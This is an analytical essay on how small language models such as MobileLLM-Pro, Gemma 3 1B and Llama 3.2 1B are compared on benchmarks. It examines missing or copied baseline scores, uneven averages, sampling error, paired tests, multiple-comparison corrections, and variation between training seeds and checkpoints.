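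Chen and colleagues supplied the missing score in a re-test six months later. Gemma scored 36.8 to the other model's 43.2, a gap of 32 questions, so the empty cell had not hidden a loss for the other model.

Chen and colleagues didn't run the needle test, so Gemma's cell is still empty. MobileLLM-Pro scored 100, the maximum, so Gemma could at best have tied. The likelihood of a tie depends on the length of the test documents, which Huber and colleagues don't give. Gemma 3 1B can take in about 32,000 tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for MobileLLM-Pro and Llama 3.2 1B. If some documents were longer than Gemma's limit, it would probably have missed many of the items planted in them. MobileLLM-Pro scored only 6.7 early in its training, when its training texts had been at most 2,048 tokens long. But if every document fitted within 32,000 tokens, Gemma could quite possibly have scored 100.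 Google published long-context scores only for the larger Gemma 3 models.

### Wins claimed without a score

Empty cells matter more in Huber and colleagues' table for the instruction-tuned models, where Gemma has scores on only four of the nine benchmarks. They say MobileLLM-Pro outperforms both Gemma and Llama on seven benchmarks, but Gemma has scores on only two of those seven, the coding tests MBPP and HumanEval. On another of the seven, the summarization test TLDR9+, MobileLLM-Pro and Llama both score 16.8.

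Chen and colleagues later tested the tuned models on two of the benchmarks where Gemma's score was missing, and this time Gemma came out ahead:

| Tuned model | ARC-Challenge, 2025 | 2026 | HellaSwag, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MobileLLM-Pro | 62.7 | 35.8 | 58.4 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | — | 40.1 | — | 57.8 |

The re-test shows that nobody should have counted those empty cells as wins, but it doesn't prove that Gemma would have won in 2025. Huber and colleagues posed every question as a conversation and scored the model's final response, while Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer texts. MobileLLM-Pro's 27-point drop on ARC-Challenge shows how different the two tests were.

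Gemma also has no score on the summarization and rewriting benchmarks, which are among the seven claimed wins. Human raters in the same report's small trial slightly favored Gemma's answers on those two tasks.

Three of the four scores given for Gemma match Google's published figures, but the MMLU score does not. Huber and colleagues give the tuned Gemma 29.9, while Google reports 38.8 and Chen and colleagues measured 40.0. Huber and colleagues don't explain the difference. MobileLLM-Pro, at 44.8, is ahead of Gemma in every case, but its lead is 14.9 points with their figure and only 6.0 with Google's.

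### Averages over different rows

Missing cells also affect averages, since a model's average depends on which tests go into it. These are the averages of the base-model scores in Meta's table:

| Rows included | MobileLLM-Pro | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every row where the model has a score | 60.16 | 51.90 | 52.28 |
| The nine rows that all three share | 57.57 | 51.90 | 49.01 |

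Llama is slightly ahead of Gemma in the first row, but Gemma leads by 2.9 points in the second, even though the individual scores are the same in both. Llama's first average includes its 96.80 on the needle test, which is far above its other scores, while Gemma's average includes no such score. Including the needle test and OBQA raises Llama's average by 3.3 points.

Missing scores similarly inflate MobileLLM-Pro's lead over Gemma. Averaging all the scores listed for each model gives a lead of 8.3 points. Meta reports 5.7 points on its model card, which is the fair figure because it includes only benchmarks with scores for both models.

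Gemma's nine scores add up to 467.08. Its lowest possible eleven-row average, with 0 on both missing tests, is therefore 467.08 ÷ 11 = 42.5, and its highest, with 100 on both, is 667.08 ÷ 11 = 60.6. The upper limit is slightly above MobileLLM-Pro's 60.16, so Gemma could in principle have had the higher average.

In practice, Gemma could not have drawn level, because it would have needed 194.6 of the 200 points available on OBQA and the needle test. Even with a perfect needle score, it would have needed 94.6% on OBQA, where no base model in Chen and colleagues' tests scored above 45%. Huber and colleagues' claim about the average therefore holds without the missing scores, but their claim about every metric depends on them. With the re-test's 36.8 for OBQA and a perfect needle score, Gemma's average would be 54.9, still 5.3 points behind.

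Huber and colleagues also print an average that doesn't match the rows above it. One of their tables compares the full-precision MobileLLM-Pro with two 4-bit versions, one for ordinary phone processors and one for accelerator chips. It lists all eleven benchmarks and ends with a row labelled "Average":

| | Full precision | 4-bit, processor | 4-bit, accelerator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average as printed | 61.81 | 61.08 | 60.42 |
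| Mean of all eleven rows | 60.16 | 59.55 | 58.60 |
| Mean without OBQA | 61.81 | 61.08 | 60.42 |

All three printed averages are what one gets by leaving out OBQA. Huber and colleagues don't mention leaving it out or give a reason. (In an ablation table whose averages omit the needle test, they do say so.)

The omission hardly affects the table's intended comparison. With all eleven rows included, the average loss from compression falls from 0.7 to 0.6 points for the processor version and rises from 1.4 to 1.6 for the accelerator version. But the printed average of 61.81 could mislead if someone reused it elsewhere. Comparing it with Gemma's nine-row average of 51.90 would suggest a lead of 9.9 points, although the lead on shared rows is 5.7.

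### Whether to copy or re-run

The obvious reason to copy scores is to save computing time, which adds up when a table has many large baseline models and tests that require long written answers. That is a weak reason for a gap like the one on OBQA. Scoring a 1B model on 500 questions with four short options each should take a few minutes on one graphics card, and Huber and colleagues already had the tuned Gemma running for their human trial.

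A better reason is that a model's developers usually know how to get good results from it. They know which token must start the prompt and which format the model handles well, and they have no motive to make it look weak. A competitor might get these details wrong without noticing. Llama's low TriviaQA score in the 2025 table may be an example. If Huber and colleagues did run the Llama column themselves, their setup understated the performance of a model from their own company. Over the nine shared rows, Llama's 2025 scores are on average 2.3 points lower than in the re-test, while Gemma's copied scores are on average 0.4 points higher. This is only one table, but it is a reason not to assume that re-running a rival's model is always fairer to it.

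The drawback of copied scores is that each model's own developer prepared the test and could choose settings that favor its model. Finding out which of two models is better at a task requires giving both the same test, which is why Chen and colleagues re-ran every baseline. Their table for base models reports all 140 baseline scores, covering ten rivals on fourteen benchmarks. A re-run also gives the developers each model's answer to each question, which a published average doesn't include.

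Re-running baselines seems the better default for models this small, provided the developers first check their setup against published results, as the Open-1B developers did with OLMo 2 1B. If a re-run scores far below the published result, as Gemma's did on TriviaQA, they can look for a fault and report both scores if they find none.

Where copying is unavoidable, the table should give the source and the number of examples for each score. For Gemma 3 1B, four of the rows could look like this:

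| Benchmark | Published by Google (examples) | Re-run by Meta, 2026 (examples) |
|---|---:|---:|
| HellaSwag | 62.3 (10) | 62.2 (0) |
| TriviaQA | 39.8 (5) | 35.7 (5) |
| OBQA | Not published | 36.8 (0) |
| Needle in a haystack | Not published | Not run |

These entries would show that the HellaSwag score stays about the same under two setups, that the TriviaQA score depends on who ran the test, and that nobody has yet compared Gemma with MobileLLM-Pro on the needle test.

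## Sampling error and the smallest difference a test can detect

Even when two models take the same test under the same settings, one can score higher by chance, depending on which questions the test includes. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions. MobileLLM-Pro scored 52.62% on them, but it would probably not have scored exactly that on another 1,172 equally suitable questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar questions. The published score is then an estimate of the score on the whole supply, and the standard error is the typical distance between the two.

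If a model can answer a share *p* of the supply, each question in the test adds 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. One such result has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Nobody knows the true *p*, so evaluators use the measured score. For MobileLLM-Pro on ARC-Challenge, the standard error is √(0.526 × 0.474 / 1,172) = 0.0146, or 1.46 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, in this case from 49.8% to 55.5%. If evaluators repeated the test with many new sets of questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true score.

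The difference between two models has a standard error of its own:

SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

Gemma 3 1B's standard error on ARC-Challenge is 1.42 points, so the standard error of the difference is 2.04. Dividing the 14.22-point gap by this error gives a z-value of 7.0. If two models were equally good, z would fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time, and by convention people call a result outside that range statistically significant.

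Treating benchmark questions as a random sample seems a reasonable idealisation, because hardly anyone compares models to find out how they do on those particular questions. It is still an idealisation, since nobody drew the questions at random. Zellers and colleagues kept HellaSwag items that BERT misclassified, and ARC-Challenge consists of questions that two particular programs got wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, also notes that sampling error doesn't matter to someone who cares only about a fixed list of questions, such as those in a driving test that publishes its questions in advance. Someone who cared only about the questions in TriviaQA could therefore count MobileLLM-Pro's 0.05-point advantage there as a lead.

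### The smallest gap for each test size

If the true gap between two models is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap will fall short of significance about half the time. People planning a test therefore usually aim for 80% power, meaning that the test would detect the gap in 80% of repetitions. This requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

The table shows both standards for four benchmark sizes, assuming that the two models' results are independent and that both score near 50%, where the error is largest. All figures except the number of questions are in points.

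| Questions | Benchmark | SE of one score | Gap that reaches z = 1.96 | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | OBQA | 2.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,172 | ARC-Challenge | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 3,270 | BoolQ | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10,042 | HellaSwag | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

For models that score near 75%, the smallest detectable gaps are about 13% smaller. Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many questions, so although HellaSwag has 20 times as many questions as OBQA, its smallest detectable gap is only about four and a half times smaller. A change in a training recipe that truly adds two points would usually go undetected on ARC-Challenge.

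### MobileLLM-Pro against its closer rival

Huber and colleagues report no error bars, but readers can calculate them from the scores and the number of questions. The table below compares MobileLLM-Pro with the higher-scoring rival on each benchmark. The last column repeats the calculation with the scores from Chen and colleagues' re-test, using the rival that scored higher in that re-test. Meta's table doesn't identify the question sets for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so their sizes are assumptions. The calculations use the size of the Wikipedia validation split for TriviaQA and a round 1,000 questions for Natural Questions.

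| Benchmark | Questions | Closer rival, 2025 | Lead | SE of lead | z, 2025 | z, 2026 re-test |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | Llama | 1.42 | 0.67 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | Gemma | 13.04 | 1.12 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | Llama | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| SIQA | 1,954 | Gemma | 1.97 | 1.60 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| TriviaQA | 7,993 (assumed) | Gemma | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
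| Natural Questions | 1,000 (assumed) | Gemma | 6.28 | 1.48 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | Gemma | 14.22 | 2.04 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | Gemma | 3.28 | 1.26 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | Llama | 1.74 | 1.93 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| OBQA | 500 | Llama | 6.40 | 3.10 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

In the 2025 table, six of the ten leads are larger than 1.96 standard errors. The other four, on PIQA, SIQA, WinoGrande and TriviaQA, could be due to chance in which questions were on the test. The leads on HellaSwag and PIQA are almost identical, at 1.42 and 1.41 points, but only the HellaSwag lead is significant, because that test has more questions.

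All these z-values assume that both models were tested under the same settings. This is almost certainly false for the six Gemma rows in the 2025 comparison, since Gemma's scores match the ones Google published. A z of 2.6 on ARC-Easy is good evidence that something other than the draw of questions produced the gap, but that could be the prompt or the scoring rule rather than the model.

The re-test is better evidence because all the models ran under one setup. In the re-test, z is below 1.96 only on PIQA and WinoGrande. It rises from 1.2 to 3.5 on SIQA and from about 0.1 to 3.2 on TriviaQA, even though the models are the same. Error bars on the 2025 scores would not have shown that such large shifts were possible, because the formula does not include differences in setup. It also omits variation between training runs, which matters for any claim about the recipe.

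### Counting only the questions on which two models differ

Two models compared on a benchmark usually answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The calculation so far leaves this out because it treats the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. A paired analysis uses it by comparing the models question by question.

If both models get a question right, or both get it wrong, it provides no information about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only two counts: *b*, the number of questions that only model A gets right, and *c*, the number that only model B gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to favour A as B, and

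z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

should usually lie between −1.96 and 1.96. Many researchers subtract 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* to allow for the fact that counts are whole numbers. When fewer than 25 questions separate the models, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact version instead, which works out the probability as for a series of coin tosses.

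Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions, and A scores 54% to B's 51%. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 2.23 points, so z is 1.3 and the result is "no significant difference". Here are two invented sets of answers that would both produce these scores:

| | Similar models | Dissimilar models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 480 | 300 |
| Only A right | 60 | 240 |
| Only B right | 30 | 210 |
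| Both wrong | 430 | 250 |
| A's score | 54% | 54% |
| B's score | 51% | 51% |
| z from McNemar's test | 3.2 | 1.4 |

In the first case, A is right on 60 of the 90 questions that only one model gets right. If you tossed a fair coin 90 times, you would get a split at least that uneven only about twice in a thousand tries, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. In the second case, A is right on 240 of 450 such questions, which could easily happen by chance. The unpaired formula gives nearly the same answer as the second case because two models with these scores would disagree on about half the questions if their results were independent.

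A published table contains only the last two percentages, 54 and 51. With those scores, the models could disagree on as few as 30 questions, which gives a z of 5.5, or as many as 950, which gives a z of 1.0. Readers therefore need the results for each question, or at least the two counts *b* and *c*. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) releases the raw scores of 19 models on every test item, so anyone can recompute the comparisons without a graphics card.

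Wang offers a rule of thumb for tables without this data. He compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. The paired standard error would then be smaller than the unpaired one by a factor of about √2. The gaps detectable 80% of the time would fall to 6.3 points with 500 questions, 4.1 with 1,172, 2.4 with 3,270 and 1.4 with 10,042.

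The rule would raise MobileLLM-Pro's z-values over Llama in the 2025 table from 1.0 to 1.4 on PIQA and from 0.9 to 1.3 on WinoGrande, still below the 1.96 needed for significance. Its 26-question lead on PIQA would be significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 176 of the 1,838 questions, or just under 10%, but under Wang's rule they would disagree on about 18%. Wang also warns that models near random chance behave more like independent ones, so the rule may be too generous for a weak model on a two-option test.

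Closely related systems can disagree much less. The top five tuned systems in *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for directing requests in twelve languages, disagree on only 3.6% of its 322 items on average. Even so, the smallest gap the test can detect among them is 3.6 points (at a stricter 1% significance level), and the largest gap between any two is 2.8. The benchmark doesn't rank systems by language because each language has only about 26 items, and two systems that disagree on a quarter of those would need to be 34 points apart for the test to detect a difference.

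The missing counts are fairly easy to get for one-billion-parameter models. Anyone can download MobileLLM-Pro and Llama 3.2 1B, run both through the same harness and save their answers. The developers of a new model could get the counts even more easily, but only for rivals they test themselves.

### Ten rows at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm, on average, once in twenty comparisons between equally good models. With ten independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so a long table is quite likely to contain a "significant" row by chance.

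Holm's correction keeps the probability of any false alarm in the table at or below 5%. Each row has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal. In a table of ten rows, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 10, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on. Once one fails, all the larger ones fail too. In Meta's 2025 table, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and Natural Questions pass. ARC-Easy is next, with a p-value of 0.009, and fails against a limit of 0.007. HellaSwag and OBQA, at 0.03 and 0.04, therefore also fail.

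The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, and the ARC-Easy result would pass it. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) uses this correction for comparisons between many pairs of models. Most differences remain significant, but models with nearly equal scores can't be distinguished.

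Correcting for multiple comparisons can change whether a difference counts as significant. *More Than Just Style* (2026), a study of how personality influences language models, tested a Llama model with about three billion parameters on 2,000 BoolQ questions under two conditions. The scores differed by 1.4 points, with a paired p-value of 0.02 before the correction and above 0.2 after it.

Someone who looks through ten rows and reports the ones that stand out needs to correct for multiple comparisons. Huber and colleagues claim a lead on every metric, so each row has to pass on its own. The ordinary 5% level is enough for this, without a correction, because a false claim would require luck in every row where the lead isn't real. The claim is only as well supported as its weakest row, which is TriviaQA in the 2025 table and WinoGrande in the re-test.

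Several small leads in the same direction can be stronger evidence together than any one of them alone. MobileLLM-Pro leads Llama on all ten benchmarks in the table above, and if each result were a separate coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 1,024. Wang suggests a way to take the sizes of the leads into account too, by adding their z-values and dividing by the square root of the number of leads. For HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, where Llama was the closer rival in 2025, this gives (2.13 + 1.00 + 0.90) ÷ √3 = 2.3, which is higher than any of the three separate z-values.

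This arithmetic assumes that errors on different benchmarks are independent. That is reasonable for the error from sampling questions, since the benchmarks mostly contain different questions. But a lucky training run, or a prompt format that suits one model, could raise many scores together. If the errors in every pair of rows had a correlation of 0.5, the combined z for the three benchmarks would fall to 1.6, and the probability of ten wins out of ten would rise from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 11.

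So the run of wins makes it more likely that MobileLLM-Pro's small leads on PIQA and WinoGrande are real, but by less than the coin-toss calculation suggests. Counting wins also ignores how precisely each test measures. In an invented example from Miller, one model wins two of three benchmarks, but the only significant difference is on the third, where the other model leads.

### The dispute over error bars

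Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends that reports give the number of questions in each benchmark and put the standard error in parentheses below each score. For comparisons of two models, he also recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' answers. He gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. In his worked example, detecting a three-point gap 80% of the time takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000.

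That example assumes each answer gets a continuous score, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer. The benchmarks in Meta's table mark each answer only as right or wrong, which loses information. If two models disagree on a quarter of the questions, Miller's formula gives about 2,200 as the number of questions needed to detect the same three-point gap. Of the eight multiple-choice tests, only HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Easy have that many.

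Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using Miller's intervals for small tests. The intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 results on tests of 3 to 100 questions, from models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and on smaller tests they contained it even less often.

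The formula fails most clearly when a score is at or near 0% or 100%. MobileLLM-Pro scored 100% on the needle-in-a-haystack test, so its standard error is √(1 × 0 / n) = 0, which wrongly implies that the model could never miss. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which still has some width at a score of 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. If the needle test had 100 independent trials, the Wilson interval would run from 96.3% to 100%.

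They argue that there is no reason to keep the old formula, because these methods are just as easy to use and work no worse on large tests. They deliberately don't name a test size at which the old formula becomes safe, whereas Wang considers it adequate above about 100 questions.

For the multiple-choice rows in Meta's table, the choice of method makes little difference. On OBQA, the smallest of those tests, the ordinary interval for MobileLLM-Pro runs from 39.3% to 47.9% and the Wilson interval from 39.3% to 48.0%. The Bayesian approach does have the advantage of giving the probability that one model is truly better, which is what readers usually want to know. If the models are treated as independent, MobileLLM-Pro has about an 84% chance of being truly better than Llama on PIQA, which is more informative than "not significant".

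Sampling error can be much larger when questions are related. If several questions concern one passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. To correct for this, Miller uses a clustered standard error, which accounts for how closely results agree within each group. With Anthropic's models, he found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

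Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, where each template produces many versions of a school arithmetic problem. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, scores typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, scores varied by 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time. This is far worse than what Bowyer and colleagues found with 100 unrelated questions.

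A standard formula from survey sampling describes the effect. With *m* questions per source and a correlation of ρ between results from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In Qiu's data ρ is about 0.74, so using ten versions of each template multiplies the variance by 7.7, and the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Clustered methods don't fully solve the problem when there are few groups. With ten templates, the intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from earlier data and widening the simple interval accordingly.

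Even a weak correlation between related items could change a borderline result in Meta's table. If HellaSwag items were in groups of three from the same video or article, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, MobileLLM-Pro's z over Llama would fall from 2.13 to 1.94, below the usual 1.96 threshold. On TriviaQA, the standard error would also be too small if *n* included the overlapping entries from both validation splits.

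Wang questions whether an error bar for each model is useful. The unpaired standard error depends only on the score and the number of questions, so printing it adds no information, and it exaggerates the uncertainty in a comparison. In his example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test, and by 8 points in a paired one. If each model answers every problem many times and the results are averaged, a difference of 2 to 4 points can be enough.

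The averaging wouldn't help with Meta's multiple-choice rows, since a cloze score involves no random choice of answer. Wang's objection to printing simple standard errors also assumes that readers know the number of questions. Huber and colleagues don't give that number for any row, so Miller's format would have improved their table, though paired results would have been better still.

### Testing on 1,000 questions

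In OLMES, Gu and colleagues use only 1,000 questions from any benchmark that has more than 1,500. They accept the extra sampling error because they think prompt formatting and similar choices matter more.

The standard error of a single score near 50% is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 0.5 points with all 10,042 from HellaSwag. Both are small compared with the 17 points that Llama gained on TriviaQA between Meta's two reports.

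The argument is weaker for the gap between two models, because a change of setup can move both scores together. On SIQA, MobileLLM-Pro lost 2.5 points in the re-test and Llama lost 2.8, so the gap changed by 0.3. More questions would still have made the estimate of that gap more precise. Scores don't always move together, as Llama's TriviaQA score shows, but developers who run every model under one documented setup have already removed much of the variation that Gu and colleagues worry about.

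With only 1,000 questions per benchmark, two leads in the 2025 table would no longer be significant. The unpaired z would fall from 2.1 to 0.7 on HellaSwag and from 2.6 to 1.7 on ARC-Easy, while the BoolQ lead would remain significant at 6.4. A paired test would recover some of the loss, and is still possible because OLMES gives every model the same 1,000 questions.

The saving is worthwhile for someone who tests a 70-billion-parameter model or dozens of checkpoints during training. For a release table that compares three one-billion-parameter models, running the full sets takes little compute and is necessary to establish a lead of one or two points.

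## Variation between training runs and checkpoints

A fair test can establish whether MobileLLM-Pro answers more questions correctly than Gemma 3 1B. But when Huber and colleagues credit the model's performance to their training strategies and choice of data, they are making a claim about a training recipe, which can produce many different models. If Meta trained the model again, changing only the random numbers, the new model would score slightly differently.

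A standard error covers luck in the choice of questions but treats the model's weights as fixed. To find out how much the scores depend on luck in training, someone has to repeat the training and measure the spread. Suppose scores from one recipe have a standard deviation of σ between runs, and scores from a rival recipe vary just as much. The gap between one run of each then has a standard deviation of

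√(σ² + σ²) ≈ 1.41σ

If the standard deviation between training runs of the same recipe (σ) is one point, single runs of two equally good recipes will differ by more than 2.8 points about once in twenty comparisons. Training each recipe three times and comparing the averages lowers that threshold to 1.6 points.

Most researchers can't afford to repeat their training runs. *on'ona* (2026), a paper on a new design for the embedding table, compares sixteen finished models on eight benchmarks, and each of its main results comes from one seed. It includes a few repeated runs from separate control experiments but warns readers not to treat them as uncertainty estimates.

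### Where the variation comes from

Training runs vary partly because of the seed, a setting that determines the random numbers a model starts with and usually the order in which it gets its training text. Hardware adds a little more variation. In *on'ona*, two runs that differed only in how the work was split across graphics cards finished 0.001 apart in loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Two runs of a smaller model with different seeds finished 0.008 apart.

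Scores also move up and down within a single run. Developers save checkpoints at regular intervals, and a checkpoint slightly earlier than the released one may score higher on one benchmark and lower on another. Releasing the earlier checkpoint instead would change the published scores, although the training recipe would be practically the same.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest public study of seeds, compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, using 45 newly trained models and five existing ones. Accuracy was mostly stable between seeds, but models trained with different seeds often answered the same question differently. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance alone would make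 two models agree on 30% of the questions, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 65%.

Two models trained with the same recipe can have nearly the same score even though many of the questions they answer correctly are different. With enough questions, a paired test might find a significant difference between the two models. That difference would be real for those models, but it couldn't show that one recipe was better, because both used the same one.

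In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the loss spiked during training and the scores fell more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a laboratory that trained this model only once could have gotten one of these runs and attributed the low scores to the training recipe.

### How large it is at about one billion parameters

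Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic experiments. Changing the random seed moved BoolQ scores by up to 3 points and most other multiple-choice scores, in a suite that included HellaSwag and both ARC sets, by 1 to 3 points. Scores on most tests with written answers, including a version of TriviaQA that gives the model a text to read, moved by 3 to 5 points. The variation was similar when only the random starting weights changed and the order of the training text stayed fixed. Allen-Zhu concludes that most differences between model designs are too small to detect at this scale.

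Those figures are gaps between runs, which are normally larger than a standard deviation. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on 25 datasets with three seeds each. They found standard deviations of up to 2 points for some datasets on most benchmarks, which is roughly consistent with the swings Allen-Zhu reported.

Other experiments found less variation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose developers went back to the point where 90% of the training was complete and finished it three times with different text. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial random numbers. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured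 the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. These are the standard deviations in points:

| Experiment | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | BoolQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 2 1B, last 30 checkpoints | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.6B model, last 10% of training repeated | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | — | — |
| 7B model, ten initialisations | 0.2 | — | 0.8 | — | 0.5 |

The first row is approximate because Heineman and colleagues give the spread as a share of the average score, which is converted here to points using MobileLLM-Pro's scores. They also report that ARC-Challenge scores stayed within a 1.7-point range over the final 30 checkpoints of 1B training, which is narrower than a standard deviation of 1.1 would normally produce. The second row probably understates the variation between complete runs, because its three models share most of their training.

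Of the five benchmarks in the first row, HellaSwag scores vary least and BoolQ scores vary most. BoolQ has nearly three times as many questions as ARC-Challenge, so the number of questions can't fully explain the differences. A more likely cause is that every BoolQ question has a yes-or-no answer, so a small shift in a model's general tendency to answer "yes" can change many answers at once.

Madaan and colleagues point out that the standard deviation between seeds is generally well below the half-width of the 95% interval from sampling questions. But that half-width is about two standard errors, and a standard deviation should be compared with one. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation between seeds is 0.80 points and the standard error is 1.40. On TriviaQA, they are 0.45 and 0.42, so the choice of seed adds about as much uncertainty as the choice of questions. They also found that the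 spread between seeds stayed fairly constant as the models improved, so it may be similar in models trained for longer.

Averages over many benchmarks are much steadier, because gains on some tests offset losses on others. The three versions of the 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten tests. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Adding a first stage of training on artificial sequences raised these averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points when runs with the same seed were compared. The gains varied less than the scores because using the same seed for both versions seems to cancel some of the random variation.

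These figures help interpret the ablations in the MobileLLM-Pro report. Huber and colleagues give only one score for each version, but the gains of 10.6 points from their data mixture and 4.4 from distillation are very unlikely to come from the seed. Before they extended the model to long texts, its average was 53.74. Training on dedicated long documents lowered it to 47.86, while their own method left it at 53.57. The seed is also very unlikely to explain the difference between these two methods, but the loss of 0.17 points from their own method is too small to distinguish from no loss.

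### Choosing data with small models

Training noise matters most to developers who have to choose a recipe before testing it at full size. They usually train small models on each candidate dataset and hope that the dataset that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. Magnusson and colleagues, mostly at Ai2, measured how often this works.

Their 25 datasets included well-known collections of web text and variants with different filtering or mixtures. They trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, always with 100 tokens of text per parameter. At the largest size they averaged the scores from three complete runs on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, all in cloze form, and treated the dataset with the higher average as the true winner of each pair. The share of pairs in which the small models pick the same winner is called decision accuracy:

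decision accuracy = pairs ranked the same way at both sizes ÷ all pairs

Comparisons using models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, or roughly 240 of 300, whereas guessing would get 50%. That figure combines easy pairs with hard ones. Accuracy is presumably closer to 50% when two datasets are nearly equal in quality, though a wrong choice between them also matters less.

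Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to models of several sizes and extending it to one billion parameters. None gave better decisions for the same amount of computing than ranking models of one size.

The computing needed to identify the better dataset depended heavily on the benchmark. With ARC-Easy, about a hundred-thousandth of the computing needed for the final models was enough to identify it consistently. HellaSwag required far more, and BoolQ was almost useless until the researchers looked at unfinished checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter models themselves.

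It isn't clear how far the 80% figure applies to a model such as MobileLLM-Pro. Meta trained that model on about 1,300 tokens per parameter, while Magnusson and colleagues tested only 100 tokens per parameter. A dataset that is best for a short training run could lack enough useful new text for a long one.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

Heineman and colleagues, also at Ai2, wanted a way to tell in advance, using little compute, which benchmarks are useful for such decisions. They used 30 benchmarks and several hundred models (375 in the abstract, 465 in the main text) with 60 million to 32 billion parameters.

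They define noise using the last *n* checkpoints of one training run. If the scores are m₁ to mₙ and their mean is m̄, then

noise = √( Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1) ) ÷ m̄

This is the ordinary standard deviation divided by the mean. Signal is the largest gap between any two models in a group trained with similar amounts of computing, divided by the group's mean score:

signal = max |mⱼ − mₖ| ÷ m̄

The signal-to-noise ratio divides the gap between the best and worst models (signal) by the variation among one model's late checkpoints (noise), both measured relative to the average score. Developers want a large signal and low noise. Among open models trained with about as much computing as OLMo 2 1B, HellaSwag has a signal of 0.180 and a noise of 0.005. At an average score of 60%, the best and worst models would be about 11 points apart, while one model's late checkpoints would vary by about 0.3 points.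 BoolQ has a signal of 0.116 and a noise of 0.024. At an average of 70%, the gap would be about 8 points and the variation about 1.7 points.

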